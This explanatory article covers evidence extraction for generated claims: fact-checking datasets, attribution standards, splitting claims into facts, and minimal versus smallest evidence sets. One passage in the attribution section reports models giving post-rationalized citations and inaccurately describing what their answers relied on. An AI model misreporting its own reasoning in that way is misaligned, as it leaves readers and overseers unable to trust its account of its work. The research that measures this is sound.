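# Linking generated claims to the source sentences that support them

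## What evidence extraction asks for

Evidence extraction is the task of finding the sentences in a source text that support a given statement. The statement usually comes from a language model (a program trained to produce text by predicting the next word) that was summarizing a document or answering a question. The result is a short list of source sentences that lets a reader check the statement without reading the whole document.

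*USB* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of eight summarization tasks built on Wikipedia articles. In its evidence extraction task, a system receives a source document and one sentence of a summary, and must identify a minimal set of source sentences that together support all the facts in the summary sentence. A fact here is a single statement that a reader can check by itself. One summary sentence often contains several facts, so a source sentence that supports only one of them is not enough. Source sentences can also support a fact in combination when none of them supports it alone. The set is minimal if removing any sentence would leave some fact without full support. Without this condition, a system could return the entire document and never miss any evidence.

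The definition presupposes that supporting sentences exist. They do in USB, because annotators removed anything from the summaries that the articles did not support. A sentence generated by a language model may not be fully supported, so the correct result may be an empty set or a set that supports only part of the sentence.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model writes this generated sentence: "The Harlow Bridge, whose designer was born in Porto, opened in 1931." The source it worked from has six sentences:

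- s1: "Ines Marr designed the Harlow Bridge."
- s2: "Marr was born in Porto."
- s3: "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931."
- s4: "Work on the Harlow Bridge began in 1929, and it opened two years later."
- s5: "The Porto-born designer of the Harlow Bridge, Ines Marr, chose a steel arch."
- s6: "Repairs closed it in 1974."

The generated sentence states that the designer of the Harlow Bridge was born in Porto and that the bridge opened in 1931. It also implies that the bridge had a designer, but the fact about Porto already entails this. Evidence extraction means choosing a group of sentences from s1 to s6 that supports both facts and includes no unnecessary sentences.

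### Fact checking and the demand for evidence

The task developed in automated fact checking, where a program reads a claim and judges whether it is true. Early datasets tested only the verdict. One contained 12,800 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and the journalists' justifications for their rulings. Programs could not use the justifications in that form, so the experiments classified each claim from its wording and from data about the person who made it. A system could do well on such a test without consulting any source.

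*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) required systems to return evidence as well as a verdict. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting information from Wikipedia sentences and then altering it. They negated it, swapped one name for another, or made it broader or narrower. In a separate pass, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from labeled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. A system earns credit on such a claim only if it returns the right label and a complete set of those sentences.

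One FEVER claim reads "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Checking it requires two sentences from different Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one stating that the county is the most populous in the country. A system that returns only one of them gets no credit. About 17% of FEVER claims require combining several sentences.

Thorne and colleagues also built a baseline system that was simple even for 2018. It picked the five Wikipedia pages whose vocabulary best matched the claim, then the five best-matching sentences from those pages, and passed these to a model that chose the label. It labeled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but the figure fell to 31.87% when the evidence also had to be correct. More than a third of the correct labels therefore came with evidence that did not match what the annotators had marked, which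 scoring the labels alone would not have shown.

### Precision, recall and F1

Unlike a verdict, which is right or wrong, a set of evidence sentences can be partly right. Researchers usually score it against a reference set of sentences that human annotators marked. Precision is the share of the returned sentences that are in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the system returned. If a system returns five sentences, and three of them are among the four in the reference set, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

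Returning more sentences tends to raise recall and lower precision, so a single score has to balance them. The usual choice is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the case just given, F1 is about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system can't score well by excelling at one and neglecting the other. The FEVER baseline had a precision of 10.79% and a recall of 45.89%, which gave it an F1 of 17.47%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. Its precision was low partly because it returned five sentences for every claim, which caps precision at 20% when a claim has one reference sentence.

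The accuracy of these scores depends on the reference set. To test theirs, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who searched all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. Measured against the experts' evidence, the regular annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so nearly everything they marked was sound, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. Scored against the regular annotations, a system that returned one of those sentences would lose precision even though the evidence was good. In about 22% of the 961 errors that Thorne and colleagues examined by hand, their own baseline had retrieved evidence that the annotators had overlooked.

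### Entailment models

Human judgment of support is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats Dagan and colleagues' standard definition, in which a text T entails a text H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". This is looser than logical proof because it depends on what an ordinary reader would consider likely. Entailment also runs in one direction. "The bridge opened in 1931" entails "The bridge opened before 1950", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

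Entailment models learn from labeled examples. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced 570,000 sentence pairs written and labeled by people, about a hundred times more than any similar earlier resource. With that many examples, a neural network could compete with older methods.

An entailment model has to be given the evidence it judges from, and in FEVER, finding that evidence turned out to be the harder part. Thorne and colleagues' entailment model labeled 80.82% of the development claims correctly when given the annotators' evidence, but 52.09% when given the sentences that the baseline had picked.

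### From fact checking to citations

A fact checker starts from a claim that a person wrote, but the same problem arises for text that a model writes. It became pressing with retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A retriever searches a collection of texts (in their case 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each) and picks a handful close to the question. A generator, the language model proper, then reads the question and the passages and writes the answer. Such a system draws on the retrieved passages, which anyone can inspect, and on what the model absorbed in training, which is stored in numerical weights that nobody can simply read.

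Retrieval alone does not attach references to an answer, so developers had to add them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that backed its answers with quotations. Software checked that each quotation was verbatim, and people judged whether it supported the answer. By 2023 the commercial services Bing Chat and Perplexity were answering questions with references to web pages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for this kind of output. In ALCE, a model cites short passages for the sentences it writes, and an entailment model checks whether the passages cited for each sentence together support it.

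Gao and colleagues chose not to require a minimal set of citations. They reasoned that human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and that readers may welcome several citations for medical advice. That policy is sensible for an answer that people will read, but in evidence extraction a redundant sentence is an error.

The other difference is the size of the unit cited. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. The systems cited whole documents in 43% of the papers, paragraphs in 40%, and sentences in only 12%, though the finer levels were growing faster. A correct citation to a long document can still leave the reader to do most of the searching.

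Some systems from 2026 come closer to the USB definition. *SPIRE* (2026) describes a retrieval system whose instructions tell the model to select the minimal set of text pieces that provide evidence. The instructions count it as a fault to select a piece because "the model knows the answer anyway." *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes an entry to TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. In this entry, a model first extracts claims of at most 22 words, each tied to the evidence that contains it. Each claim then becomes one sentence with only that claim's citations, and a further check labels the sentence as fully, partly or not supported.

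### Three questions under one name

Most of this work is called attribution, but the term is used for three questions that need different tests: whether the source supports the claim, which of its sentences support it, and whether the model used those sentences when it wrote the claim.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, complained that the term "attribution" was overloaded and split it in two. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution names one that helped produce it, which in their account is mostly a training document. The split is useful, but corroborative attribution still covers both whether support exists and where it is.

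*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for whether support exists, which people can apply without technical training. A statement s passes if a listener would affirm "According to P, s," where P is the source. A statement can pass and still be false, because P may be wrong, and Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of sources to other measures. (Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" in FEVER for much the same reason.) The test also doesn't locate the support within P, which is the task of evidence extraction. Someone could read all six Harlow Bridge sentences and agree that the generated sentence follows from them without picking out the ones that matter.

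Whether the model used the sentences is a question about cause. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document stating exactly that. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output, including the citation, is the same in both cases. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes the same distinction between correct and faithful citations. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so those sources cannot have shaped the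 answer, even if they support it.

Lewis and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2020. On one set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Clues in the passages may explain some of those correct answers, but not all of the model's knowledge came from retrieval. Given only the words "The Sun", the generator completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises* without a retrieved passage.

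A source sentence can also influence an output without supporting it. Suppose a model misreads s6, which is about the repairs, and writes that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1974. Without s6, the model probably wouldn't have made the error, so s6 influenced the output even though it doesn't support the claim.

Evidence extraction cannot detect what a model relied on when it wrote a sentence, because its only inputs are a source and the sentence. It would return the same evidence set if a person had written the sentence from memory. To learn what a model relied on, researchers have to intervene on the model or its input, most simply by removing part of the input and running the model again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven frontier models. They put a user's suggested answer next to a question, asked each model what its answer had relied on, and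 compared its report with what happened when they withheld the suggestion. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect reporting scores 1.00.

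## What counts as a fact, and when a sentence supports it

The Harlow Bridge sentence divides easily into two facts, and most readers would agree on which source sentences support them. Real sentences are often harder to divide and harder to match to their sources. Anyone who extracts evidence has to decide where one fact ends and the next begins, and then what a source sentence must contain to support each fact.

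### Splitting a sentence into facts

Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WICE*, paired Wikipedia sentences with the web articles they cite. They gave GPT-3.5, the strongest model available to them at the time, six examples of split sentences and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts." They call this method Claim-Split and the parts subclaims. Sentences yielded three subclaims on average. They excluded sentences that yielded only one subclaim or more than six.

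A list of subclaims should cover everything in the sentence and add nothing to it. Paid annotators checked both conditions for 700 sentences. The list was complete for 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the subclaims were faithful to the original. Errors of either kind affected 8.6% of the sentences, and Kamoi and colleagues corrected those by hand.

Annotators then compared each subclaim with the cited article and labeled it as supported, partially supported or not supported. They also marked the supporting sentences in the article and highlighted any unsupported words in the subclaim. A whole sentence is labeled supported if all its subclaims are supported, not supported if all of them are not supported, and partially supported otherwise. In the development data, 55.8% of subclaims had full support, but only 33.0% of whole sentences did. More than half of the sentences (54.7%) were partially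 supported, and for these the subclaim labels show which parts lack full support. These figures overstate how often Wikipedia's citations fall short, because Kamoi and colleagues had already used an entailment model to filter out sentences that were easy to confirm.

Splitting sentences into subclaims also changed how well entailment models performed. Kamoi and colleagues had each model score the subclaims separately, then combined the scores into one for the sentence. Strictly, the sentence should get the lowest of these scores, since one unsupported subclaim means the sentence is not fully supported. They found that rule too sensitive to a single mistake by the entailment model or by Claim-Split, so they used the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score but also depends on the others.

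They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. On the WICE sentences, AUROC rose for all five models they compared, by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Accuracy rose for three of the models and fell for the other two, in one case from 75.1% to 71.5%. AUROC can rise when accuracy falls because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the sentences, while accuracy also depends on the cutoff score above which a sentence counts as supported. Splitting may have improved the ranking but left the cutoff in the wrong place.

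GPT-4, a stronger model, also judged subclaims more accurately than whole sentences. When Kamoi and colleagues gave it the right evidence, it judged 92% of a sample of 100 subclaims correctly, but only 77% of 100 whole sentences. Humans were 94.4% accurate on subclaims and 92.0% accurate on sentences.

Splitting sentences into facts has since become common practice. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* to test citations to video and audio. They first set aside sentences that state a step of reasoning, such as a conclusion beginning with "Therefore", and keep those that describe something observable. They then split these into facts and replace pronouns with names. Even the initial sorting is hard to automate. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tried for it, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two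 kinds of sentence) of 84.2% against human labels.

### How splitting goes wrong

A Wikipedia sentence in WICE states that Elisabeth Murdoch set up the company Shine Limited after she quit as a broadcaster. Claim-Split produced one subclaim about her setting up the company and another about her quitting, but dropped the word "after". A source that gave the two events in the opposite order would therefore support both subclaims but contradict the original sentence. Another sentence reads "Howard lives in Camden, London with his wife Cerys, a doctor". Its subclaims included Cerys's profession but omitted that the couple live together.

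Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each summary as a whole, because two passages can each be faithful to a source and still misrepresent it together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

It is also unclear how small the pieces should be. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence contains one fact about each state, but someone could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists", and there is no obvious point at which to stop. The number of facts in a text therefore depends partly on how they are extracted. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same 396 chatbot answers, and in one test the number of claims per method ranged from 7,420 to 27,717. For evidence extraction,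 a reasonable limit is to drop any fact that another fact on the list entails. This removes "California exists", just as it removed the implied fact that the Harlow Bridge had a designer.

#### Missing context and ambiguity

Extracting a fact from its sentence can also remove context that its meaning depends on. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clash with "John Smith's support for government regulations". A program might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim has no pronoun or other sign that context is missing, but a fact checker who found Smith opposing health care regulation might call it false.

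They therefore look for missing context through its effects. They write the fullest possible version of a claim, retrieve evidence for the short and full versions, and compare the verdicts. For every method they tested, about a fifth of the claims failed, either because the verdict changed or because the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

The problem is smaller when the source is fixed in advance. One WICE subclaim begins "The fresco is of figures", and a reader who saw only the subclaim would need a long description to identify the fresco. But the cited article is already about the right fresco, and Kamoi and colleagues found that giving their models the text around a claim did not help. They suggest that this text would matter much more if a system had to search for its own documents.

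Sometimes the sentence itself has no single meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson built an extraction method called Claimify, which uses a language model in three stages:

1. **Selection** removes content that nobody could verify, such as opinions.
2. **Disambiguation** looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. In "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have done both things or only one.
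3. **Decomposition** splits what remains into claims and puts in brackets any words that the model inferred from the context.

Claimify treats an ambiguity as resolved if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning from the surrounding text. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the model. Without the disambiguation stage, the score for capturing the verifiable content of a sentence and leaving out the rest fell from 83.7 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Claimify may still accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because the sentence contains no ambiguous word, although nobody can check it without knowing the period.

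If an evidence extraction system discards an ambiguous sentence, the reader still sees the sentence but gets no evidence for it. It may be better to report that the sentence has several readings and give evidence for each.

#### Letting the reader choose

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader choose the unit by highlighting the words to be traced. If the reader highlights "They deserve to know what they are eating," the system replaces "They" with "consumers" so that the statement makes sense alone, then looks for passages in the source that together entail it. This gives the reader less to check, since the passages supporting one fact in a human-annotated dataset averaged 128 characters, compared with 231 for a whole sentence.

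Replacing the pronoun makes the search harder, because the source passages must also show who "they" are. Hirsch and colleagues checked a small sample by hand. For summaries, the full source documents supported 91.5% of the rewritten facts, but the passages that a prompted language model selected supported only 39.0%. For answers to questions, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. The model's selections often left out the document's general subject. In one case, it found the passages listing several "issues" but none showing that they concerned the Supreme Court. The highlights in these experiments came from a program that imitated readers, so it is uncertain whether people would select similar units.

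### The standard for support

Each separate fact then needs a test of support. Rashkin and colleagues call the exact form of their "According to P, s" test "attributable to identified sources". They define it first for standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can interpret knowing only when they are used. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because the reader can't tell what point in his life it refers to.

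Let P be a set of parts of a collection of sources, such as sentences or paragraphs. A standalone proposition s at time t is attributable to P if and only if a "generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the statement "According to P, s", with s interpreted relative to t.

Most sentences in a conversation or an article depend on what came before, so the full definition replaces the sentence with its explicature. This is a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and needs no earlier text to make sense. Suppose that someone asks how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the reply is "He was 25 years old." Written out in full, the reply means that Harrison was 25 when his album was released, and that fuller statement is its explicature. A sentence in its context meets the standard if four conditions hold:

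- The system supplies P along with the sentence.
- The sentence is interpretable in its context.
- Its explicature is a standalone proposition.
- The explicature is attributable to P.

The "chosen level of confidence" makes the standard adjustable, so someone checking a drug dose could demand near certainty while accepting less for a film summary. In their own study, Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to be strict and to fail an output if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail.

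#### Relevance, wording and truth

A sentence can be about the right subject without supporting the fact. Sentence s6 in the Harlow Bridge source, "Repairs closed it in 1974", is about the right bridge but supports neither fact in the generated sentence.

Similar wording is not a reliable sign that a sentence supports a claim. "The Harlow Bridge did not open in 1931" contradicts the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, although the two share almost every word. A sentence can also support a claim that is worded differently. WICE contains the claim "United defeated Arsenal 5–4", and its evidence includes the words "the 'Busby Babes' held out for a famous 5-4 victory". That passage names neither United nor Arsenal, but it supports the claim for a reader who knows that the Busby Babes were a Manchester United team and can tell from the context who their opponents were.

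Models can learn to treat shared wording as a sign of support, because the two tend to occur together in some datasets. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the fact-checking dataset FEVER, claims and evidence shared 69% of their words when the evidence supported the claim, 59% when it refuted the claim, and 54% when there was not enough evidence to decide.

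Support is also separate from truth. If the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 but a misprint in the source gives 1913, the source supports the false date and not the true one. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in WICE are true but cite documents that do not establish them.

### Hard cases

**Background knowledge.** Suppose a source says a singer was born in Los Angeles, and a summary says she is from California. Accepting the source as support takes two steps. The reader must know that Los Angeles is in California, which few would dispute, and must assume that someone born in a place is from it. The second step is less certain, because she may have left as a baby and grown up in Texas. In USB, Krishna and colleagues let annotators keep summary content that the article only implied, so the annotator must decide how much a birthplace implies.

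A source may support most of a claim but lack a number or qualifier. For example, a claim from FEVER states that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. If the source said only that he revised it, it would not support "heavily". To test whether models notice such gaps, Atanasova and colleagues removed whole sentences, or optional elements such as dates, numbers and adverbs, from the evidence for claims in three fact-checking datasets. They then asked annotators whether the remaining text was still enough.

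Atanasova and colleagues used three models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. All had reached the right verdict with the complete evidence. In 430 of 1,000 cases where all three also classified the reduced evidence as sufficient, the annotators judged that something necessary was missing. The models detected missing date expressions with 63% accuracy, but missing adverbial expressions with only 21%. When all three classified the evidence as insufficient, they were right in 972 of 1,000 cases.

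Atanasova and colleagues reduced the problem by training BERT on additional examples with evidence removed, which raised its F1 on this test from 58.15 to 74.98 for one of the datasets. The newer language models tested in LAQuer also selected plausible passages that lacked something the fact required, which suggests that the problem persisted.

**Arithmetic.** According to sentence s4, work on the Harlow Bridge began in 1929 and the bridge opened "two years later". Adding two to 1929 gives 1931, so a typical reader would accept s4 as support for that opening date. The inference could still be wrong, because a writer might also say "two years later" if work began in December 1929 and the bridge opened 25 months later, in January 1932. Whether this remote possibility matters depends on the chosen level of confidence.

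A claim that relies on arithmetic can also rely on unstated assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. These add up to 558 minutes, but to accept the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim, like the source, refers to the cinema versions.

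### Partial support

Partial support is easy to recognize when a sentence has several facts. Sentence s3 gives the opening date of the Harlow Bridge but doesn't mention the designer, so it partially supports the generated sentence and fully supports one of its two facts. Splitting sentences into separate facts resolves most such cases. In WICE, the share of partially supported items fell from 54.7% for sentences to 18.2% for subclaims.

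The boundary between partial support and no support is poorly defined. Under the rule that Kamoi and colleagues used, an annotator who finds a subclaim less than fully supported highlights the words that lack support. If every word is highlighted, the subclaim is not supported, but if even one word is left unhighlighted, it is partially supported. Suppose that a source mentions the Harlow Bridge but gives no opening date. In the subclaim "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931", one annotator might highlight only "1931", while another might highlight every word because they think a shared name supports nothing.

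Annotators found partially supported subclaims harder to annotate. Annotators who agreed on the label all chose exactly the same supporting sentences for 56.1% of the supported subclaims but only 34.4% of the partially supported ones. Kamoi and colleagues also discarded the highlighting for about a quarter of the partially supported subclaims in the development data because the annotators differed too much.

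They also used the label in another sense. To train their models, they divided each article into passages and labeled a passage as partially supporting a claim if it contained some, but not all, of the supporting sentences. By that rule, s2, which reads only "Marr was born in Porto", would partially support the fact that the designer of the Harlow Bridge was born in Porto. But s2 does not mention the bridge, so it supports the fact only jointly with s1, which names Marr as the designer. Without s1, it supports no part of the fact. If a system uses one label for both situations, a reader cannot tell whether the claim goes beyond the source or the evidence set only needs another sentence.

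### Quotation, compression and inference

Supported sentences also differ in how they derive from their sources. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, which sets the task of tracing each sentence of a text to its source sentences, distinguish three main types:

- **Quotation** copies all or part of a source sentence word for word.
- **Compression** paraphrases or summarizes, typically drawing on several source sentences.
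- **Inference** states something that follows logically from one or more source sentences.

"The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931" is a quotation of s3 and an inference from s4. One generated sentence can also combine types, for example by compressing two source sentences and quoting a third.

The boundaries between these categories differ from paper to paper. *GenProve* (2026) uses the same three names as TROVE but counts a close paraphrase as quotation. The fact that the designer of the Harlow Bridge was born in Porto is close in wording to s5, "The Porto-born designer of the Harlow Bridge, Ines Marr, chose a steel arch." It could therefore be quotation under GenProve's definition and compression under TROVE's. When the same fact comes from s1 and s2, it could be compression, because it merges two sentences, or inference, because the reader has to work out that Marr is the designer.

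Annotators for TROVE agreed less on the type of relation than on which sentences were the sources. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 to 0.74 for finding the source sentences and 0.49 to 0.62 for naming the relation.

Zhu and colleagues have a fourth category, "others", for relations such as negation and contradiction. It is needed because a generated sentence can originate in a source and still contradict it. If a model reads s2, "Marr was born in Porto", and writes that she was not, its sentence comes from s2, but s2 is not evidence for it.

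Linking a claim in real text to its source often requires inference. Kamoi and colleagues examined 127 WICE subclaims with at least some support and found that 52.8% required an inference about the situation described and a further 3.1% required background knowledge. In a sample of 50 FEVER claims, the figures were 24% and 2%. FEVER's annotators wrote their claims from Wikipedia sentences, which probably kept the claims closer to their sources.

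### Whose knowledge counts

All of these judgments depend on a reader, which invites an objection. If the passage about the Busby Babes supports a claim about Manchester United only for a football fan, then support depends on the reader as well as the source and the claim, and an evidence set can be correct only for a particular reader.

Rashkin and colleagues' generic hearer is an idealization, and they acknowledge that the cultural background and expertise of real annotators will affect the results. Two of them reviewed samples that their trained annotators had already judged, and they sometimes disagreed with the annotators. In one example, an answer about "john mayer" relied on a document whose relevant passage used only the name "mayer". The annotators accepted that this was the same man, but the two researchers did not.

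One option is to exclude outside knowledge, as Atanasova and colleagues did when they told their annotators not to use anything they knew about the claim. Many found this difficult, and relying on common knowledge was one of the main causes of error in the qualifying test. But those who passed agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, which is good evidence that people can learn to apply a strict rule consistently.

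No rule can exclude all background knowledge, however, because reading requires some. Rashkin and colleagues point out that even understanding the sentence about George Harrison and "his album" requires knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. It is also hard to separate inference from background knowledge. Kamoi and colleagues treat "Wilhelmina Slater is a person" as an inference from a sentence describing her as a fictional character, but a strict reader might object that a fictional character is not a person.

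A more modest reply is that a standard needs only enough agreement to be useful. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and took the majority view. Their agreement on attribution ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the annotators worked as one team and had the same training, so some of the agreement may reflect shared habits. On question answering, their agreement was 0.76 with one another and 0.54 with the experts.

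The most informative approach is to write down the knowledge that a judgment relies on. If the source states that Los Angeles is in California, an annotator can add that sentence to the evidence set. If it does not, the annotator can record the fact as an assumption. Anyone can then inspect the text that support depends on, and people who disagree can see which assumption they disagree about. The size of the evidence set still depends on the intended reader, because only a reader who doesn't know where Los Angeles is needs the sentence about California.

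## What makes an evidence set minimal

Several groups of source sentences may support a generated sentence, even when readers agree on the facts it contains and on what supports them. Five of the six Harlow Bridge sentences help to establish one of the two facts, in different combinations. The goal of evidence extraction is to find a minimal group, but "minimal" has two common meanings, which can lead to different choices of sentences.

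### Sufficient, minimal and smallest sets

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, stated the problem formally. The input is a claim and a list of candidate pieces of evidence, which may be sentences or longer snippets. A subset of the candidates fully supports the claim if its pieces together entail the whole claim. The goal is to find a "minimal evidence group", which fully supports the claim, contains no redundant piece and has as few pieces as possible.

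The last two conditions are different. For a source E and a generated sentence c:

- S is sufficient if a reader who accepts the sentences in S would have to accept every fact in c.
- S is minimal if it is sufficient and, for each sentence s in S, the set S \ {s} (S with s removed) is not sufficient.
- S is smallest if it is sufficient and no sufficient set has fewer sentences.

A smallest sufficient set is always minimal, because if it contained an unnecessary sentence, removing it would leave a smaller sufficient set. But a minimal set need not be smallest. Checking that a set is minimal requires comparing it only with its own subsets, while checking that it is smallest requires ruling out every smaller set in the source. Mathematicians often use "minimal" for a set with no unnecessary sentences and "minimum" for a smallest set. Li and colleagues call these two conditions "non-redundancy"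 and "minimality", respectively.

The paper's example is a claim that a radio station played an unreleased song on the anniversary of a singer's death. Two of the candidate pieces of evidence are redundant with each other, and either one fully supports the claim when combined with a third. The claim therefore has two smallest evidence sets, so even the strictest definition doesn't always give a single answer.

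### Solving the Harlow Bridge example

The Harlow Bridge source has six sentences and therefore 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty subsets. The sentences that help with the designer's birthplace (s1, s2 and s5) don't help with the opening date, and those that give the date (s3 and s4) don't help with the birthplace. This makes it possible to count the choices separately and multiply them:

- The birthplace needs either s5, or s1 and s2 together. There are eight ways to include or omit these three sentences. Four of them include s5, and one more includes s1 and s2 without s5, which makes five.
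- The date needs s3 or s4. Three of the four ways to include or omit them contain at least one.
- Sentence s6 supports neither fact, so it can be in or out, which makes two.

There are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 sufficient sets. A minimal set supports each fact in only one way and omits s6. There are two ways to support the birthplace and two to support the date, which gives four minimal sets: {s3, s5}, {s4, s5}, {s1, s2, s3} and {s1, s2, s4}. No single sentence supports both facts, so the two pairs are the smallest sets.

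| Sentences in the set | Subsets | Sufficient | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 30 | 4 |

Whether a sentence is necessary depends on which others are present. Deleting any one of the six source sentences leaves enough support for the claim, but {s3, s5} is no longer sufficient without s5. *CoverSynth* (2026), a paper on generating tests for search systems, applies the same idea to reference evidence. It measures necessity as the share of evidence units whose removal makes a reader model answer wrongly. This share falls when several units provide the same information.

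The counts also depend on the standard for support. A reader who demands near certainty might reject s4 because the date has to be inferred from it. Only s3 would then support the date, leaving 20 sufficient sets, two minimal sets and one smallest set, {s3, s5}.

### Why the smallest set is harder to find

One can find a minimal set by starting with the whole source and trying to remove each sentence once, keeping it only if the remaining sentences don't support the claim without it. If the sentences are tried in order from s6 to s1, the procedure removes s6, s5 and s4 and ends with {s1, s2, s3}. If they are tried from s1 to s6, it ends with {s4, s5}. Each run takes six judgments of support and yields a minimal set, but only the second yields a smallest one, and the procedure gives no way to tell which order will find a smaller set.

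A system that builds a set from nothing has the same limitation. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a paper on checking claims in short videos, describes a method that adds evidence until a model is confident enough of its verdict, then removes any that is no longer needed. No single remaining unit can then be dropped, but the set is "not guaranteed to be globally minimal."

#### The link to Set Cover

Li and colleagues proved that finding a smallest set is hard in general by relating it to Set Cover, a classic problem in computer science. In Set Cover, one has a list of items and a collection of subsets of them, and must choose the fewest subsets that together contain every item. The proof shows that any Set Cover problem can be rewritten as an evidence problem:

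1. Turn each item into a fact, and write one generated sentence that states all the facts.
2. Turn each subset into a source sentence that states exactly the facts for the items in that subset.
3. Find a smallest evidence set for the generated sentence.
4. Translate the chosen source sentences back into subsets. They cover every item, and no smaller choice would.

Suppose the items are four towns and the subsets are {Porto, Braga}, {Braga, Faro} and {Faro, Lagos}. The generated sentence becomes "The tour stopped in Porto, Braga, Faro and Lagos", and the first source sentence becomes "The tour stopped in Porto and Braga." The smallest evidence set is the first and third source sentences, which correspond to the fewest subsets that cover all four towns.

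A fast method for every evidence problem would therefore also solve every Set Cover problem quickly. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that the yes-or-no version of Set Cover, which asks whether k subsets are enough, is NP-complete. No known method is fast in all cases for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would lead to fast methods for all the others. Finding a smallest evidence set is at least as hard as these problems, which makes it "NP-hard".

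Li and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 version that the evidence problem can be reduced "to a Set Cover-like problem". That would show only that the evidence problem is no harder than such a problem. Proving that it is hard requires reducing Set Cover to the evidence problem, as the proof in the 2024 version does.

#### What the result means for an ordinary document

NP-hardness is about how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so a particular document can still be easy. For example, a person can list all 63 non-empty subsets of the sentences in the Harlow Bridge source on a sheet of paper.

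Longer sources have far too many subsets to list. The web articles that Kamoi and colleagues collected for WICE average about 120 sentences, which gives more than 10³⁶ subsets. But a search for a smallest set can start with single sentences, then try pairs and triples, and stop at the first size at which a set supports the claim. A 120-sentence article has 288,100 sets of up to three sentences, which would take many language model calls to check, but not an impossible number. A ten-sentence abstract has 175 such sets.

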